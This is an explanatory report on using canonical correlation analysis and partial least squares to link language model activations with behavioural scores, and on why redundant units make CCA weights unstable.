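# Linking language model activations to behaviour with CCA and PLS, and the effect of redundant units

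## Activations and behaviour as two blocks of data

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and partial least squares (PLS) are statistical methods that find patterns shared by two tables of measurements, where matching rows describe the same case. Both methods give every column a weight and add up the weighted columns, which turns each table into one score per case. CCA chooses the weights that maximise the correlation between the two sets of scores. PLS, in its symmetric form, maximises their covariance, which also depends on how much the scores vary. Neuroscientists have long used both methods to relate brain scans to test results. Researchers have since applied them to large language models, with the model's internal activity in one table and measures of its behaviour in the other.

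A language model's activations can fill thousands of columns, many of them near-copies or mixtures of one another. Under these conditions, CCA weights can change a great deal from one sample to the next. PLS is more stable, but it favours whatever varies most in the activations, even if it has little to do with behaviour. Most of the evidence on this trade-off comes from brain imaging, surveys and simulated data, so applying it to language models is partly an inference.

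Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 prompts and, for each one, records 4,096 activation values and five scores for the answer: how much of it the model made up, how confident the model said it was, whether it refused, how much it hedged, and how readily it agreed with the user. The activation block, X, and the behaviour block, Y, then have 1,000 rows each, with 4,096 columns in X and 5 in Y. Row 312 of X and row 312 of Y belong to the same prompt. This matching of rows is the only link between the blocks, so shuffling the rows of Y alone would destroy it.

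### What can serve as a unit

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A unit is one position in such a list, and its values across all the cases form one column of X.

Researchers can fill the activation block with several kinds of values. One is the residual stream, a running sum for each token. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds the outputs of attention, which moves information between tokens, and of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. Another is the MLP's neurons, whose values pass through a nonlinear function before the MLP mixes them together again. A researcher can also train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few active features from a very large set.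 SAE features can give the block many more columns than rows. *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) described 1,006 articles with 16,384 features at a single layer, about sixteen columns for every row.

The choice matters because CCA and PLS put a weight on each column, and the weight is only informative if the column means something by itself. Neurons have an advantage because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives it a role that a random mixture of neurons would lack (researchers call this a privileged basis). In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they used neurons instead of the MLP's output, and with a better attribution method some 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the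 behaviour. But even a small set of neurons that causes a behaviour may be hard to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) manually checked 50 neurons and 50 SAE features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found the neurons much harder to interpret, since they typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

Researchers have usually assumed that single coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary and only directions matter. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. Using 627 sentences, they matched each unit of one model to its most correlated unit in another. They then rotated the axes at random, which changes the coordinates but preserves every distance between sentences. The average correlation between matched units fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in every pair of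 models. The original axes also did much worse than the best rotation the team could find. A large weight on one residual-stream coordinate therefore gives a little information about that coordinate, but much less than its high rank would suggest.

### From many tokens to one row

A prompt of 200 tokens produces 200 lists of activations, but X holds only one list per prompt. The simplest solution is to keep the last token's activations, which in these models can depend on all the earlier tokens. Averaging over tokens weights them equally but dilutes a signal that appears in only a few places. Taking each unit's maximum across tokens keeps such brief signals but is sensitive to outliers.

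No single pooling rule is best in every study. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 rules on 17 concepts and three models by how well a linear predictor could separate passages with a concept from passages without it. The study measured this by AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a random positive passage above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The best rule, which averages over windows of text, reached 0.780, and the last token reached 0.764. The gap was larger on concepts of medium difficulty, between 0.04 and 0.11, and the plain average was also more consistent across models than the last token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token did best for environmental content and the maximum did best for social and governance content. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the maximum did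 worse than the last token in all six comparisons, but it estimated its directions at the last token and only then applied them to every token, so this result is weak evidence about a block built from maxima from the start.

Whether a row uses tokens from the model's input or its response may matter more than how those tokens are combined. Suresh and colleagues used only the text the model was about to summarise, so anything they found in the activations preceded the behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, averaged over the tokens of the model's response. This is sensible for studying the character a model is playing, but the activations may then be linked to behaviour because they reflect what the model has already done. For example, if the response contains the words "I can't help with that", the activations on those words will reflect the refusal.

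### Scores for behaviour

A behavioural measure is any number that describes what the model did in a given case. To measure hallucination, Suresh and colleagues had a small model, Gemma 2B-IT, summarise articles, and a separate rating model checked each summary against its source and scored it from 0 (nothing invented) to 1. Refusal scores often come from a second language model acting as judge. The judge's instructions in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) set a complete refusal at 0 and a direct answer at 100, so a high "refusal score" means the model did not refuse, and the sign of a weight is easy to misread.

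Researchers collect stated confidence by asking the model for it. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers the model ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a tenth of the probability scale. The answer is a fair measure of what the model states, but a poor stand-in for the uncertainty in its output probabilities. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), changing the tone of a prompt could raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to those probabilities.

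Questionnaire scores need the most care. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models' answers on standard questionnaires about values and personality with the probabilities they gave to realistic responses, and the two methods ranked the traits quite differently. Models posing as human respondents also tend to use a narrower range of the answer scale than people do, which *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) measures with its own metric. This is a problem for a two-block analysis because when a column barely varies, there is almost nothing in it to relate to the other block.

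One column of the behaviour block can also combine two behaviours. A single refusal score, for example, covers both requests a model refuses because it lacks the knowledge and requests it refuses because they are unsafe. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports partly separate directions in the activations for these two kinds of refusal.

### What a row stands for

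In the running example, each row is a prompt, so a correlation between the blocks means that answers and activations vary together across prompts. With other kinds of rows, the same calculation means something different. Lu and colleagues had models play 275 characters, collected 1,200 responses for each, and averaged the activations into one row per character and degree of role-play, which gave 377 to 463 rows depending on the model. A row can also be a simulated survey respondent, in which case all its answers must come from the same respondent. Answers generated one question at a time may not fit together as one person's would, a problem that *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) addresses.

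Saved checkpoints from a training run can also serve as cases. The Pythia and OLMo-2 model families include many, and *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracks summary measures of the activations across them. But neighbouring checkpoints closely resemble each other, so a hundred of them carry far less information than a hundred independent cases.

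A row can also be a whole model, at least in the behaviour block. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. A matching activation block would be hard to build because unit 17 in one model has no particular relation to unit 17 in another, the models differ in width, and the companies behind many of them do not release activations.

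### Variance, correlation and principal components

The variance of a column measures how widely its values spread. It is the sum of the squared differences between each value and the column's average, divided by the number of rows minus one. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two columns is calculated the same way as the variance, except that each row's difference in the first column is multiplied by its difference in the second instead of being squared. It is positive when the columns rise and fall together. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the columns' scales.

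Covariance and correlation can rank units differently. Suppose the hallucination score has a standard deviation of 0.3. A unit with a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.1 with that score has a covariance of 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6. A unit with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 has a covariance of 0.24. Covariance ranks the first unit higher because its activation varies much more, even though it is only weakly correlated with the score.

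Standardising removes this effect for single columns. The researcher subtracts each column's average and divides by its standard deviation, so every column has variance 1 and covariance equals correlation. But a weighted sum of similar units can still have a much larger variance than any one of them. For example, if 100 standardised units are perfectly correlated and each has a weight of 0.1, so that the squared weights add up to 1, their weighted sum has a variance of 100. A single unit with a weight of 1 has a variance of 1.

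Principal component analysis (PCA) finds groups of units that vary together. The first principal component is the weighted sum of units with the highest variance, among all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1. The second has the highest variance among sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. When a few components account for most of the variance, the block contains many redundant units, which can be predicted almost exactly from others. Activations tend to have this redundancy. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements about harmful prompts, each prompt had a row of 4,096 averaged activations, and 119 components accounted for 95% of the variance. Lu and colleagues needed only 4 to 19 components to account for 70% of the variance across their characters.

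Figures like these depend on how many cases are in the rows and which ones they are. There can't be more components than cases, so the running example has at most 999 with any variance, and activations from a small set of prompts will seem to need few components whatever the model. The components that Lu and colleagues found across characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat.

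### Two blocks or five probes

Researchers usually connect activations to behaviour by training a probe, a small predictor (here a linear one), on the activations while leaving the model unchanged. With five behavioural scores, one could train a probe for each to measure how well the activations predict it. A probe is the right tool for someone who only wants to flag hallucinations.

Five probes do not show how many different things they detect. Behavioural scores overlap, sometimes heavily. Across the 50 models that Plisiecki and colleagues tested, one principal component explained 47.1% of the variance in 45 questionnaire scores that nominally ranged from empathy to cognitive style. In the running example, the probes for invention, stated confidence and hedging might all rely on one pattern in the model, a tendency to bluff. A two-block method would return that pattern as a single component,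 with positive weights on invention and confidence, a negative weight on hedging, and a matching set of weights on the units. It would then look for further links unrelated to those already found, up to a total of five, the number of columns in the smaller block. PCA on Y alone could also show that the three scores vary together, but not whether anything in the activations varies with them.

Checking columns one pair at a time is no substitute either. The example contains 4,096 × 5 = 20,480 pairs, and about 1,000 of them would be significant at the conventional 5% level even if none were related. McIntosh (2021), in *Comparison of Canonical Correlation and Partial Least Squares analyses*, notes that a pattern spread thinly over many variables may also be hard to see in any one of them.

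In the two-block approach, a component is harder to name than a single score, and its make-up depends on which behaviours the researcher put in Y. Redundant units cause the same trouble here as in ordinary regression probes. The example has 1,000 rows and 4,101 columns, or about 0.24 samples per feature, which is very little data for estimating weights of any kind.

### Origins

Hotelling introduced CCA in *Relations between Two Sets of Variates* (1936). The rows were people, with mental test scores in one block and physical measurements in the other, and the aim was to find "the number and nature of the independent relations of mind and body". In a 1954 memorandum, *A Factor Analysis Method for Critical Experiments*, the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker described a method for two batteries of tests taken by the same people, which he published in 1958 as *An Inter-Battery Method of Factor Analysis*.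 It derives the common factors only from the correlations between the batteries, ignoring those within each battery, as symmetric PLS does today. PLS goes back to Herman Wold's work of 1966 and was used early on in chemistry, remote sensing and toxicology. McIntosh, Bookstein and colleagues brought it to brain imaging in *Spatial Pattern Analysis of Functional Brain Images Using Partial Least Squares* (1996), relating scans of people memorising and recognising faces to the task and to their reaction times. Brain imaging studies still use it, recently for alcohol use disorder in *Resting State Functional Connectivity Patterns Associate with Alcohol Use Disorder Characteristics* (2025) and for mental health in *Linking the "inner" and "outer" self to mental health and brain networks* (2026). PLS now has two forms. Brain researchers mostly use the name for PLS correlation, which is the symmetric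 form. The other is PLS regression, which extracts components of X to predict Y and which Suresh and colleagues used for their hallucination scores.

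## How CCA and PLS find linked patterns

CCA can be written as maximising covariance, just as PLS correlation does. The two methods then differ only in the constraints they place on the weights, and most of their practical differences follow from those constraints.

Once every column of X and Y is standardised, the methods need only three tables of correlations. Rxx contains the correlations among the units, Ryy contains those among the behaviours, and Rxy, the cross-block matrix, contains the correlation of each unit with each behaviour. In the running example, Rxy has 4,096 rows and 5 columns. Let a be the list of weights for the units and b the list for the behaviours, so that the scores are Xa and Yb. A prime (′) marks a transpose, and for two lists u and v of equal length, u′v is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The covariance of the two scores is a′Rxy b, and their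 variances are a′Rxx a and b′Ryy b.

Some limit on the weights is necessary because doubling them doubles the covariance without finding anything new. PLS correlation fixes the length of each list:

maximise a′Rxy b, subject to a′a = 1 and b′b = 1.

CCA fixes the variance of each score:

maximise a′Rxy b, subject to a′Rxx a = 1 and b′Ryy b = 1.

When both variances equal 1, the covariance is the correlation. Karakasis and Saad (2026) point out in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* that fixing the variances doesn't limit which correlations are possible, because multiplying all the weights by a positive constant leaves a correlation unchanged.

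PLS does not constrain the variances of the scores, so it maximises the product of the correlation between the scores, the standard deviation of the X score and the standard deviation of the Y score. Scores with a lower correlation can therefore give the maximum if their standard deviations are large enough. This also means that the maximum is not on the scale of a correlation. In one of McIntosh's simulated datasets, with 50 highly correlated columns in X, the maximum was 1.345 for PLS and 0.45 for CCA.

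### Solving PLS correlation

The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength. For the cross-block matrix, it gives

Rxy = s₁u₁v₁′ + s₂u₂v₂′ + …

Each u is a list with one number per unit, and each v has one number per behaviour. All these lists have length 1, the u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The numbers s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values, which are never negative and run from largest to smallest. Putting this sum into the PLS objective gives

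a′Rxy b = s₁(a′u₁)(b′v₁) + s₂(a′u₂)(b′v₂) + …

Because a has length 1, the squares of a′u₁, a′u₂ and the rest add up to at most 1, and the same holds for b. The sum therefore cannot exceed s₁. Setting a = u₁ and b = v₁ reaches that value, so these are the weights of the first component and s₁ is the covariance of its scores. If new weights must be perpendicular to the old ones, the same argument gives u₂ and v₂, and so on. Flipping the signs of both lists of weights in a pair leaves the covariance of their scores unchanged, so two analyses can return the same component with opposite signs.

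This solution guarantees that the X score of one component is uncorrelated with the Y score of any other, as Krishnan, Williams and colleagues (2010) explain in *Partial Least Squares (PLS) methods for neuroimaging*. But the X scores of two components may well correlate with each other, because perpendicular weights do not guarantee uncorrelated scores when the units are correlated.

### CCA as PLS on whitened blocks

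A change of coordinates called whitening turns the CCA problem into the PLS problem. Whitening a block makes its columns uncorrelated, each with variance 1. To whiten X, the researcher multiplies it by Rxx^(−1/2). This replaces the units with their principal components, divides each component by its standard deviation, and rotates the result back to the original axes.

If two units, A and B, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the principal component that adds them has a variance of 1.8, and the one that subtracts them has a variance of 0.2. Whitening shrinks the sum by a factor of 1.34 and stretches the difference by a factor of 2.24. It would stretch a component with almost no variance by a very large factor, along with any noise in it.

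The cross-block matrix of the two whitened blocks is

Ω = Rxx^(−1/2) Rxy Ryy^(−1/2).

Now write ã for Rxx^(1/2)a and b̃ for Ryy^(1/2)b, the weights in the new coordinates. The CCA limits become ã′ã = 1 and b̃′b̃ = 1, and the objective becomes ã′Ωb̃. This is the PLS problem with Ω in place of Rxy, so the SVD of Ω solves it. The singular values are the correlations between the paired scores, known as canonical correlations. To get weights for the original columns, the researcher undoes the substitution:

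a = Rxx^(−1/2)u and b = Ryy^(−1/2)v.

This last step is easy to miss. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, state that the singular vectors of Ω are not yet the CCA weights. McIntosh, however, calls the singular vectors themselves "weights". Comparing CCA weights between studies therefore requires first checking which of the two each study reports.

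Whitening also makes the scores of each CCA component uncorrelated with those of every other component, both within each block and across the two blocks. PLS correlation lacks this property. The usual procedure finds the components in order of correlation, but a researcher can also find several at once by maximising the sum of their correlations. *SCoCCA* (2026), a method for breaking multi-modal representations into concepts, maximises this sum. Karakasis and Saad show that the sum alone does not determine the individual components, because applying the same rotation to both sets of scores leaves it unchanged. A further SVD is needed to separate and order the components.

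If the columns within each block are uncorrelated and standardised, Rxx and Ryy are identity matrices, Ω equals Rxy, and the two methods give the same answer. If the columns are uncorrelated but have very different variances, as principal component scores do, the methods still give different answers unless the researcher rescales each column.

Activations are far from meeting this condition. In the running example, Rxx has no inverse, because 1,000 rows cannot give all 4,096 components variance. CCA needs that inverse, so the researcher must first reduce the dimensions of X with PCA or add a small constant to the diagonal of Rxx. The second method is called ridge CCA.

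### With one behavioural score

The difference between CCA and PLS is clearest when Y has a single column, y. There are then no weights to choose for Y, and Rxy becomes a list, r, of each unit's correlation with y.

For PLS, the best a of length 1 points in the same direction as r, so the first weights are proportional to X′y. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026) starts from this formula. Each unit's weight is its own correlation with the behaviour times a constant, regardless of the other units. If y records whether the model refused and the units are centred but not scaled, X′y is proportional to the difference between the average activations on refused and answered prompts.

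For CCA, the whitened list is Rxx^(−1/2)r, and mapping it back multiplies it by Rxx^(−1/2) again. The weights are therefore proportional to Rxx^(−1)r, which equals (X′X)^(−1)X′y. These are the ordinary least squares coefficients from regressing y on all the units together, so CCA with one behaviour is equivalent to a linear probe without regularisation. The canonical correlation is the correlation between y and the regression's predictions.

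A small calculation shows how much the two sets of weights can differ. Suppose units A and B still have a correlation of 0.8, and a third unit, C, is uncorrelated with both. Suppose also that the correlations of A, B and C with a hallucination score are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Unit | Correlation with behaviour | PLS weight | CCA weight | CCA loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
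| B | 0.30 | 0.39 | −0.38 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Unit B is more active when the model hallucinates more, yet its CCA weight is negative. B correlates with A at 0.8, and A correlates with hallucination at 0.5, so the overlap with A would by itself give B a correlation with hallucination of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The actual correlation is 0.3, so at any fixed level of A, higher B goes with less hallucination. CCA uses this to improve the fit, and its score correlates with hallucination at 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the PLS score.

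### Weights, scores and loadings

The last column of the table gives each unit's loading, which is its correlation with the component's X score. A unit's weight is its coefficient in the formula for that score. B can therefore have a negative weight and a positive loading without contradiction.

Loadings also connect the two methods. In CCA, the loadings of the units are Rxx a, and the solution above implies that

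Rxx a = Rxy b / ρ,

where ρ is the canonical correlation. In PLS correlation, the weights of the units are Rxy b / s, where s is the singular value. Both are the cross-block matrix multiplied by the behaviour weights and rescaled. So whenever the two methods weight the behaviours in the same proportions, the CCA loadings of the units are proportional to their PLS weights. With one behaviour this always happens, as the table shows (0.69, 0.41 and 0.69 against 0.65, 0.39 and 0.65).

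In McIntosh's simulation with 50 columns, the behaviour weights followed the same pattern in both methods. To compare the results for X, McIntosh used the cosine, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The singular vectors from PLS and CCA had cosines of only 0.40 for the first component and 0.53 for the second, but the CCA loadings matched the PLS weights with cosines of 0.99. Two papers could therefore appear to disagree about which units matter because one reports CCA weights and the other PLS weights, even though the underlying link is much the same.

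Papers use different names for these quantities. Krishnan and colleagues call PLS weights "saliences". *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships* (Nakua, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses "loadings" for what this report calls weights. Papers on PLS regression often use "loadings" for the coefficients that rebuild X from its scores. When the columns of X are standardised, these coefficients are proportional to the correlations between the columns and the scores.

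### Rescaling and rotating the units

A researcher often has some freedom in how to express the activations, for instance in their scale or their axes. CCA's correlations do not depend on these choices. Suppose the researcher replaces X with XA, where A is any invertible matrix, meaning that its effect can be undone. Every score Xa that was available before is still available, with the weights A⁻¹a, because

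(XA)(A⁻¹a) = Xa.

The reverse is also true, so the old and new blocks can produce the same scores. CCA's objective and constraints depend only on the scores' variances, the correlation between them, and the requirement that later scores be uncorrelated with earlier ones, so it selects the same scores, with the same correlations. The same argument applies to Y. Karakasis and Saad prove the result differently, by showing that the change rotates Ω, which does not change its singular values. The weights do change, from a to A⁻¹a, so a ranking of units by CCA weight still depends on the coordinates.

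Unlike CCA, PLS is affected by the scale of each unit, because it limits the length of the weight vector. A unit whose values are ten times larger can make the same contribution to the score with a tenth of the weight. In the earlier example, a weakly related but highly variable unit had a covariance of 0.6 with the hallucination score, and a strongly related one had only 0.24. Without standardising, PLS weights the two units in proportion to these covariances. The weakly related unit gets 2.5 times the weight and varies 20 times as much, so its part of the score has 50 times the standard deviation of the other's. After standardising, the weights are in proportion to the correlations, 0.1 and 0.8.

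Standardising the columns can change the result of PLS because it replaces the covariances in the cross-block matrix with correlations. In CCA, it leaves every correlation unchanged and only multiplies each weight by its column's original standard deviation. Researchers often standardise before CCA anyway to make the weights comparable, as *A whitening approach to probabilistic canonical correlation analysis for omics data integration* (2018) notes.

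Rotation makes it harder to decide whether to standardise residual-stream coordinates. Rotating the axes preserves the length of every list of weights, so PLS on units that are only centred gives the same scores before and after. Standardising each coordinate after the rotation can change the scores, because the rescaling depends on the choice of axes. de Varda and colleagues found that the original axes of the residual stream are only slightly special, so standardising them ties the PLS result to a largely arbitrary choice. Without standardising, however, the directions with the most variance dominate. Standardising is easier to defend for neurons, since each column has its own role.

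### Later components in PLS regression

PLS regression begins with the same pair of weights as PLS correlation. Helmer and colleagues note that the common variants of PLS all share their first component and differ only in later ones. PLS correlation reads every component off a single SVD. PLS regression goes back to the data after each component and removes what it has already used, a step called deflation. Krishnan and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop:

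1. Take the SVD of the current cross-block matrix and keep only the first pair of weights, w for the units and c for the behaviours.
2. Compute the X score t = Xw and rescale it to length 1.
3. Subtract from each unit the part that t predicts. The new block is X − tp′, where p = X′t.
4. Predict the behaviours from t, subtract the predictions from Y, and return to step 1.

After step 3, every column of the new X is uncorrelated with t, because (X − tp′)′t = p − p = 0. Any later score is a weighted sum of those columns, so it is uncorrelated with t too. PLS regression therefore has uncorrelated X scores, which PLS correlation does not guarantee. Swapping the two blocks also changes the analysis in PLS regression but not in PLS correlation.

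PLS correlation and PLS regression also differ in how many components they can extract. PLS correlation can extract no more than the number of columns in the smaller block, but PLS regression can continue until nothing is left of X. Krishnan and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for nine participants, each with 12 brain measurements and two behavioural scores. They extract eight components, whereas a single SVD of Rxy would give at most two. The eight components predict both behaviours perfectly, but only because eight uncorrelated sets of component scores can reproduce any nine centred values. The researcher therefore has to choose the number of components by checking predictions on cases left out of the fit.

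With one behaviour, adding components moves PLS regression towards the CCA solution. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki describe the weights of the first K components as spanning a Krylov space, the set of all weighted sums of the first K terms in the sequence X′y, (X′X)X′y, (X′X)²X′y, and so on. Each multiplication by X′X adds information about how the units overlap, and with enough terms the fit equals the least-squares fit. In the example with units A, B and C, the correlation between prediction and behaviour is 0.65 with one component, 0.69 with two and 0.73 with three, which is CCA's value. B's coefficient in the prediction falls from 0.21 to 0.05 and then to −0.28 as these components are added.

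These later components may not correspond to separate things in the model. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki point out that when the columns are correlated, PLS regression may need several components to recover a single weighted sum that determines the behaviour. So a second or third component for a single hallucination score, the kind of outcome Suresh and colleagues used, is not evidence of a second or third kind of hallucination.

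### Unique and collective contributions

In McIntosh's interpretation, CCA and PLS suit different research questions. CCA belongs to the tradition of multiple regression, where each variable counts only for what it adds to the others. PLS keeps the overlap between variables and treats it as a feature of the data. In brain imaging, CCA emphasises each region's unique contribution to behaviour, while PLS emphasises the collective contribution of sets of regions.

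The same reading applies to language models because it follows from the algebra. For example, a model might have 100 units that are almost copies of one another, each with a correlation of 0.3 with hallucination, and one other unit, uncorrelated with them, that has a correlation of 0.6. PLS would give each copy half the weight of the other unit, so the 100 copies together would contribute 50 times as much to the score as that unit does, and the score would have a correlation of only about 0.31 with hallucination. CCA in effect counts the copies as one unit. With enough data to estimate its weights, its score would have a correlation of about 0.67.

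CCA suits someone choosing a few units for a hallucination monitor, because that choice depends on each unit's unique contribution. Its weights would mislead someone who wants to know which units are involved in a behaviour, because each of the 100 copies would look nearly irrelevant on its own. PLS weights would show all of them. But PLS also gives more weight to a signal when more columns carry it, and the number of columns depends partly on the researcher's choices. Adding SAE features that split one signal into many near-duplicates would pull the PLS score towards that signal, even though the model hadn't changed.

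## Why redundant units make CCA weights unstable

CCA can distinguish two similar units only by the cases where their activations differ. If one unit is nearly a copy of the other, those differences are small, and a little noise in the behavioural scores can change the weights a lot. How much they change depends on the eigenvalues of Rxx, the units' correlation matrix.

### Error along each eigenvector

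Each eigenvector of Rxx is a list of weights of length 1 that defines one principal component of the standardised units. Its eigenvalue is the variance of that component. Call the eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, and their eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Then

Rxx = λ₁e₁e₁′ + λ₂e₂e₂′ + …

and, if no eigenvalue is zero,

Rxx^(−1) = e₁e₁′/λ₁ + e₂e₂′/λ₂ + …

With one behaviour, the CCA weights are proportional to the least-squares weights, Rxx^(−1)r, where r lists each unit's correlation with the behaviour. The part of these weights along eigenvector k is eₖ′r/λₖ, where λₖ is the variance of that component. When λₖ is tiny, dividing by it greatly enlarges any error in eₖ′r.

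To find the size of the error, suppose that y = Xβ + ε. Here β holds the true weights, and ε is noise with variance σ² that is independent from row to row. Putting this into the least-squares formula gives

(X′X)^(−1)X′y = β + (X′X)^(−1)X′ε.

The last term is the estimation error. If the activations stay fixed and only the noise changes between samples, the error has covariance matrix σ²(X′X)^(−1). Since X′X = (n − 1)Rxx, where n is the number of rows, the sampling variance of the weights along eigenvector k is

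σ² / ((n − 1)λₖ),

or about σ²/(nλₖ). Halving an eigenvalue therefore does as much damage along its eigenvector as halving the number of rows. Adding up these variances gives the total for all the weights, which *Fast Marginal Likelihood Estimation of the Ridge Parameter(s) in Ridge Regression* (2014) writes as σ² times the sum of 1 over each eigenvalue of X′X. A single tiny eigenvalue can account for most of that sum.

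PLS uses r without dividing by anything. The sampling variance of r along eigenvector k is about σ²λₖ/n, so r has the least error in the directions where the CCA weights have the most.

With several behaviours, the unit weights are Rxx^(−1)Rxy b/ρ, by the relation between weights and loadings given earlier. CCA therefore still divides by each eigenvalue of Rxx, and errors in the behaviour weights b add to the instability.

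There is also a version of the result for single units. Let R²ⱼ be the share of unit j's variance that the other units predict. The sampling variance of its weight is then

σ² / ((n − 1)(1 − R²ⱼ)).

Statisticians call 1/(1 − R²ⱼ) the variance inflation factor. It equals 10 when the other units explain 90% of a unit's variance and 100 when they explain 99%. Adding units to the block never lowers R²ⱼ and usually raises it, which is why the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) warns that extra variables increase the variance of the weights.

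### Two units that are nearly the same

Suppose two standardised units, A and B, correlate at 0.98. In one sample, A correlates at 0.50 with a hallucination score and B at 0.48. In another sample, the last two values are swapped.

| Output | First sample (A, B) | Second sample (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with behaviour | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.50 |
| Least-squares (CCA) weights | 0.75, −0.25 | −0.25, 0.75 |
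| Canonical correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CCA loadings | 0.995, 0.955 | 0.955, 0.995 |
| PLS weights | 0.72, 0.69 | 0.69, 0.72 |

The least-squares weight for A is (0.50 − 0.98 × 0.48)/(1 − 0.98²), or about 0.75. Scaling the CCA score to variance 1 roughly doubles both weights but leaves their ratio unchanged. A researcher with the first sample would conclude that A goes with more hallucination and B, if anything, with less, while a researcher with the second sample would conclude the opposite.

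Sampling differences of this size are common. Suppose both units have a true correlation of 0.49 with the behaviour. With 100 rows, each sample correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, but the two mostly rise and fall together, so the gap between them has a standard error of only about 0.017. About a quarter of such samples would have a gap of at least 0.02 in either direction. The true least-squares weights are 0.25 and 0.25, so both samples give one unit a weight with the wrong sign.

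The weights are unstable because the data vary much less along the difference between A and B than along their sum. The component that adds A and B has an eigenvalue of 1.98, and the one that subtracts them has an eigenvalue of 0.02. With 100 rows, the standard error of the weights is about 0.06 along the sum and 0.61 along the difference. Reducing the second error to the size of the first would take nearly 10,000 rows.

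This is also why the other outputs hardly change. The two CCA weights add up to about 0.495 in both samples, so the data do determine the pair's combined contribution. If the researcher applied both sets of weights to the same rows, the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.92, even though the weight vectors have a cosine of −0.61.

In this example, the canonical correlation, the loadings and the PLS weights are stable, and the scores are nearly stable. The individual CCA weights are unstable, and so is anything that depends on them, such as the sign of a unit's contribution or a ranking of the most important units.

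The loadings are this stable partly because there is only one behaviour, which makes them proportional to r. With several behaviours, they also depend on the estimated behaviour weights, which are computed from the whitened cross-block matrix and can contain its errors. In one of the survey datasets McIntosh analysed, the loadings became less reproducible in small samples, much as the weights did.

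### Exact duplicates

If A and B are identical, the eigenvalue of their difference is zero and Rxx has no inverse. Suppose that each has a correlation of 0.5 with the behaviour. Weights of 0.5 and 0 give the best possible score, but so do 0.25 and 0.25, or 100.5 and −100. More data cannot determine which pair to use. One program may drop a column and another may divide the weight equally, so the published weights depend on the software. PLS has no such ambiguity and gives both copies the same weight.

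Columns can be exactly dependent without being identical, because one unit may equal a weighted sum of many others. For example, layer normalisation, a step in some models, subtracts the average across coordinates. Before any later rescaling, the coordinates add up to zero, so each one equals minus the sum of the rest.

The same ambiguity can exist inside the network. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) shows that when the activations in a layer are linearly dependent, different parameters can produce the same function. If two neurons always have the same activation, the next layer could read from either one, or from any mixture of the two, without changing the output. It may then make little sense to ask which neuron is responsible for a behaviour.

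### Too few rows

A shortage of rows also creates zero eigenvalues, even among units that are unrelated in the population. Centring a column makes its values add up to zero, so n rows allow at most n − 1 linearly independent columns. In the running example, at least 3,097 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are zero. The researcher could change the weights along any of these eigenvectors without changing any score in the sample, but the scores for new prompts might change completely.

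The canonical correlation was stable with two units, but it becomes misleading with many. With n rows, behaviour that is pure noise points in a random direction in a space of n − 1 dimensions. A regression on p independent units covers p of those dimensions, so on average it explains p/(n − 1) of the variance. StatProofBook's *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination* proves this for normally distributed noise. The results for 1,000 rows are as follows.

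| Independent units | Expected R² from noise | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 999 independent units, the fit is perfect for any behaviour at all, including one whose rows the researcher has shuffled.

The R² expected from fitting noise depends on how many units are linearly independent, not on how strongly they correlate. A hundred linearly independent units with correlations of 0.99 fit noise as well as a hundred uncorrelated ones, because CCA's correlations are the same after any invertible linear change of coordinates. Near-redundancy makes the weights less stable without adding to this inflation of the correlation.

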